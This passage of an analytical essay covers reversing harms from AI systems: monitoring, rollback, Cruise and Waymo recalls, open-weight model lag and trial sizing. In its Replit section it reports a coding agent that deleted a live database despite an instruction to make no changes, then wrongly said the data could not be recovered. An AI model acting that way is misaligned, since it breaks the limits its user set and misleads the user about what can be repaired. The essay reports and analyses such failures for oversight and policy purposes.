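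Continuous monitoring avoids the delay, because a developer can spot a bad update and roll it back the same day. But like a canary release, it mostly tracks effects that somebody already expected. The British guide suggests also interviewing the people affected, and AI developers could interview a random sample of users each month. Each alert also needs a named person who must respond by a deadline. Otherwise, the developer may collect warnings without acting on them, as Australia did.

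For slow harms, the best approach is to review a use of AI across successive models, because the use may last for years even if the model behind it changes every few months. Reviewers would then examine what happened when a school, clinic or benefits office relied on AI for a particular task, rather than what Fable 5 did.

The benefits agency described earlier gave all four of its offices an AI agent, so it had nothing to compare the results with. It could have kept a random 5% of claims with human staff. The table shows the wrong decisions per 1,000 claims that it might then have recorded over a year.

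| Quarter | Model | Agent | Staff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 31 | 28 | +3 |
| 2 | First update | 37 | 28 | +9 |
| 3 | Second update | 36 | 40 | −4 |
| 4 | Second update | 34 | 38 | −4 |

Benefit rules became more complicated in the third quarter, so both staff and the agent made more errors. If the agency had looked only at the agent's figures, the second update would have seemed worse than the original model, with 36 errors against 31. But the second update was the first version to make fewer errors than staff working under the same rules. Over the whole year, the agent made one more error per 1,000 claims than staff did, assuming equal numbers of claims in each quarter. That average is useful for judging the agency's decision to adopt AI, but it doesn't show that one update was bad and the other good, so the agency also needs a record of which version handled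 each claim.

This method costs money because the agency has to keep enough trained staff to handle the 5%. But those staff can also take over if the agency has to switch the AI agent off, and they preserve knowledge the agency might otherwise lose. Someone outside the team that bought the system should be responsible for the review, and the contract should require the supplier to report every model change.

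A group that doesn't use a general chatbot is much harder to find. Researchers could instead follow several thousand people for years, as long-term health studies do, recording which AI systems they use and how their health, work and friendships change. This would not prove that AI caused the changes, for the same reason that the four-week ChatGPT study did not prove that heavy use made people lonely. But it could show which changes are worth testing in a randomized trial, and researchers would not have to start again whenever a company released a new model.

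## What can be undone after a release

A review or an alert is useful only if someone can then undo the damage, or at least stop it growing. Undoing can mean stopping further use, restoring the earlier state, repairing harm that has already happened, or withdrawing copies and knowledge that have spread. A government or company may easily do one of these but be unable to do another. Australia could stop Robodebt and refund the money, but neither step could help the two young men who had died. If a department publishes claimants' addresses by mistake, it can take the page down within minutes, but it can't recover copies that people have already saved.

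### Replacing a model and reversing a policy

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can replace it much faster than a government can reverse a policy. OpenAI took about a day to return to the earlier version of GPT-4o. In September 2017, the Trump administration announced the end of DACA, a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the US as children. An agency had created DACA in 2012 without a vote in Congress, which made it easy to end on paper. The Supreme Court still blocked the attempt in June 2020, partly because officials had not considered how much people had come to rely on the programme.

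Restoring an AI system's earlier behaviour takes more than reloading the old model, though. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, describes a system's configuration as:

*c* = (*k*, *d*, *f*, *θ*, *p*, *e*)

An AI system's behaviour depends on its code, its data, the rules for preparing that data, the trained model, the prompt and the computing environment. A company can restore the system's earlier behaviour only if it has kept matching versions of all six. If a bank goes back to last month's model after a bad update but keeps the prompt its staff rewrote for the new model, it is running a combination that nobody has tested.

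Rollback is harder still for robots, whose software may change mid-task. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a system of staged upgrades on a simulated robot that handles objects. The system's checks stopped every unsafe version from going live, whereas installing each new version immediately raised the rate of unsafe activations to 60% by the last of six rounds. But when a version started to misbehave after activation, rollback worked only 79.8% of the time, even though the system was built with rollback in mind. Real robots could do better or worse than this small simulation.

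### Cruise's driverless permits

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked hard but still hit her. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and started to pull the car over, dragging her forward, when the car should have stayed where it was.

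On 24 October, California's DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. Its stated reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). KQED reported that Cruise had failed to disclose the full details of the crash. The suspension had no end date, but Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so the regulator in effect moved the company back a stage.

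Two days later Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet, and on 7 November it recalled the software on 950 vehicles. By then the company had written an update that would have kept the car still, and had installed it in its supervised test cars.

The DMV's order took effect within a day, but it came 22 days after the crash. Cruise needed about three weeks for its own review because it had to search old driving data and simulate a very rare situation. The DMV already had the power to act immediately, so fuller disclosure by Cruise would probably have shortened the delay more than any new power.

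The DMV had tried a smaller step first. In August, less than seven weeks before the October crash, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, injuring the car's passenger. The DMV told Cruise to halve its active fleet, to at most 50 cars by day and 150 at night (Hull (2023)). A cap like this reduces the number of people exposed to any fault, but the fault remains in every car still driving.

Cruise did not recover from the suspension. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation, notes that the company had ceased business. The suspension was not the only reason, since General Motors blamed cost and growing competition when it gave up on robotaxis.

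### Waymo's recalls

When Waymo recalls its cars, it reports the fault to the federal regulator and changes the software, or the places and conditions in which the cars may drive. Nobody has to return a car, because Waymo owns them all.

| Fault | Vehicles | Trigger | First restriction | Software fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | Incidents from 22 September 2025 | None listed | 5–17 November 2025 |
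| Driving on flooded roads | 3,791 | One car on 20 April 2026 | Same day | Still in development in early May |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Six incidents in April 2026, then seven cars on 18 May | April, and again on 19 May | 16–29 June 2026 |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 incidents from 1 October to 9 November 2026 | 11 November, by state order | Not ready by 30 November |

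Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the school-bus fault to a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses. After the update, it sometimes made cars drive on after they had stopped for a school bus, because the software classed them as blocking the bus. Waymo wrote a fix instead of going back to the older version, and finished installing the fix 56 days after the first known incident. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

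The correction did not end the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026 (NTSB). Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the highway regulator had counted came after the fix. The fix may still have helped, because the faulty version was widely used for only about two months and the period since is much longer. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). If so, the cars may have improved, but some months after Waymo declared the fault fixed.

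Waymo had no earlier software version to return to that handled floods or construction zones safely. Both recalls cover software dating back to March 2022, so the company could only restrict where its cars drove while it worked on a fix. For floods, it did this on the day of the incident with weather controls and changes to the cars' maps, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). These restrictions weren't tight enough, and about a month later Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas (SFist, 2026).

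The fix seemed to work on freeways for a while. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the new software recognised construction zones better and slowed the cars when they might be in one. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June. But on 5 November three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV banned the cars on the state's freeways from 11 November because the incursions continued despite earlier corrections.

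Waymo then stopped driving on freeways everywhere. It had been doing so in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Within days it filed two more recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and Waymo had already fixed the fault behind the second recall, in which cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

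Thousands of driverless cars can be kept off freeways almost overnight, which no government could do with human drivers. Learning whether a repair has worked takes much longer, because the dangerous situation has to come up again. A fix should therefore be released in stages too. California now seems to be asking for something close to this. Waymo has to prove that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they return to freeways, and meanwhile it plans to test there with a trained specialist in the car.

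### Open-weight models and borrowed time

A developer can do none of this with an open-weight model, because it can't reach the copies. People can also remove the model's safeguards. When a company holds back a dangerous capability in its own model, the protection therefore lasts only until somebody publishes an open-weight model with the same capability, and the company doesn't control when that happens.

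Epoch AI, a research group, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general capability index. The gap in cyberattack skills seems to be longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October 2026, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate of four to seven months from the UK's AI Security Institute. FutureSearch cites a US government evaluation that placed one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind. FutureSearch also notes that the gap can look wider on less public tests, possibly because some models do better on familiar questions than on new ones.

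Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners in early April 2026. If open-weight models lag by four to eight months, one of similar skill would be due between August and December, though an average lag is a weak guide to any single capability. If software maintainers could repair 1,500 of the 10,000 serious flaws each month, 4,000 would still be open to attack after four months and none after seven.

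A restriction meant to give defenders time should therefore come with a list of what they have to finish and a date by which the capability will probably be public. Keeping the restriction past that date would mostly hinder honest users, since attackers would have an alternative. If the government spends 30 days testing a model before any defender can use it, that uses up a quarter of a four-month lead over open-weight models, unless their developers are also waiting for access so they can train on its answers.

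Open weights make one kind of reversal easier. A hospital that has downloaded a model can go back to last year's version whenever it likes, and no company or government can switch the model off overnight.

### What an agent has already done

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with a coding agent made by Replit. The agent deleted the app's live database, although Lemkin had told it to make no changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began to separate the databases its agents work on from live ones.

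Lemkin recovered the records because an earlier copy existed and he tried to restore it even though the agent had said they couldn't be recovered. Replacing the model would not have brought them back. A business should keep its backups where the agent can't delete them, and shouldn't rely on the agent to say what can be recovered.

The number of irreversible harms that happen before a developer can stop a faulty agent is roughly:

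*harms* = *r* × *T* × *q*

The expected number of irreversible harms is *rTq*, where *r* is the number of actions per minute, *T* the minutes until the agent stops, and *q* the share of actions that do irreversible harm. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each take ten actions a minute, and a bad update makes one action in 100,000 irreversibly harmful. If the developer needs six hours to notice the fault and restore the old version, the agents will have taken 3.6 million actions, about 36 of them irreversibly harmful. Six hours would be very fast for reversing a law, but it may be too slow for an agent.

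A company can often make an action reversible by delaying it. If every deletion waits 24 hours before it becomes final, somebody who notices a fault within six hours can cancel the deletions before any data is lost. Banks could hold large payments in the same way. Delays don't work for everything, because a message that has revealed a trade secret can't be unread, and an agent that responds to emergencies has to act immediately. Those actions may need a person's approval each time.

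### People who have come to rely on it

Stopping a system can do harm. When Anthropic cut off Fable 5 on 12 June, businesses that had built products on the model lost access whether or not their use was dangerous. A clinic that has replaced its receptionists with an AI agent can't rehire them by the next morning if the agent is shut off.

Governments have the same difficulty. From 2007 Spain guaranteed high prices for solar power, and investors built plants that would take decades to pay off. When the cost rose and Spain cut the payments, investors took Spain to international arbitration, where tribunals have awarded them more than €1 billion. Spain could change the rule, but the plants and the debts that financed them remained. The people in the DACA case had likewise chosen degrees, jobs and homes on the assumption that they could stay.

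Legislatures usually soften such changes with notice, compensation or exemptions for people who acted under the old rule. This is one reason repeal is slow, and some of that delay is worthwhile. Developers can also give notice before retiring an old model, and the protests over GPT-4o suggest they should. They can't give months of notice when a model is dangerous, so customers need something to fall back on. Alenezi recommends building in simpler substitutes, such as fixed rules, stored answers or a more basic model. The clinic's phone system could at least read out opening hours and put urgent callers through to a nurse.

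A regulator can also act more easily when users have a fallback. California could take Waymo off its freeways with modest disruption, because passengers could still ride on slower roads or take another taxi.

### How large a trial should be

If a developer can repair every likely harm, running too large a trial is a serious mistake but does no lasting damage. This is the main argument for basing a trial's size on the worst irreversible outcome rather than the average outcome.

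The rule of three gives a rough limit. After *n* uses without an irreversible harm, the upper bound on the rate is 3/*n*. At that rate, a next stage of *N* uses would cause 3*N*/*n* harms on average. If the developer is prepared to risk no more than *k* of them, then:

*N* ≤ *k* × *n*/3

Suppose an agent has completed 10,000 uses without trouble. If the worst it can do is lose someone's holiday photographs, the developer might accept 30 such losses, and the next stage could have 100,000 uses. If the worst is a death, the developer might accept only a 1% chance of one, so *k* is 0.01 and the next stage could have just 33 uses. In the second case, no clean record is long enough to justify expansion, because each new stage could add only a tiny fraction of the uses so far. The developer needs other evidence, such as simulations or engineering analysis, or must remove the agent's ability to cause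 that kind of harm.

The formula also treats harms as separate events. If one fault could hit every copy at once, as the power cut in San Francisco nearly did to Waymo's fleet, the limit should instead depend on the total loss if they all fail together.

Critics of this approach can reply that delay also does irreversible harm. Rivers reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is right, using the cars in place of human drivers would prevent 19 of every 20 serious crashes, and delaying them allows crashes that nobody can undo. A rule that counts only the harm from releasing a system will be too cautious, particularly when people already face serious danger without it.

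Whether to wait depends on how much the developer would learn. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument about building on wild land. Suppose an AI system has a 90% chance of being sound, in which case it brings benefits worth 10 a year, and a 10% chance of causing a single irreversible loss of 100. Over two years:

release to everyone now: 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8

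run a small trial for a year, then release only if sound: 0.9 × 10 = 9

Waiting is slightly better than releasing immediately, though both are worthwhile. If the developer could repair half of the loss, releasing now would be worth 13 and would be the better choice. It would also be the better choice if the harm took five years to appear, because a one-year trial would not detect it and waiting would only lose a year of benefits.

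The objection is therefore strong against long pauses that produce no evidence, but much weaker against limits on particular actions, because a developer can release widely whatever it can undo and keep the rest in a small trial. For example, all of Replit's customers could use a coding agent on a copy of their database, while a few hundred volunteers with tested backups let it change the live one.
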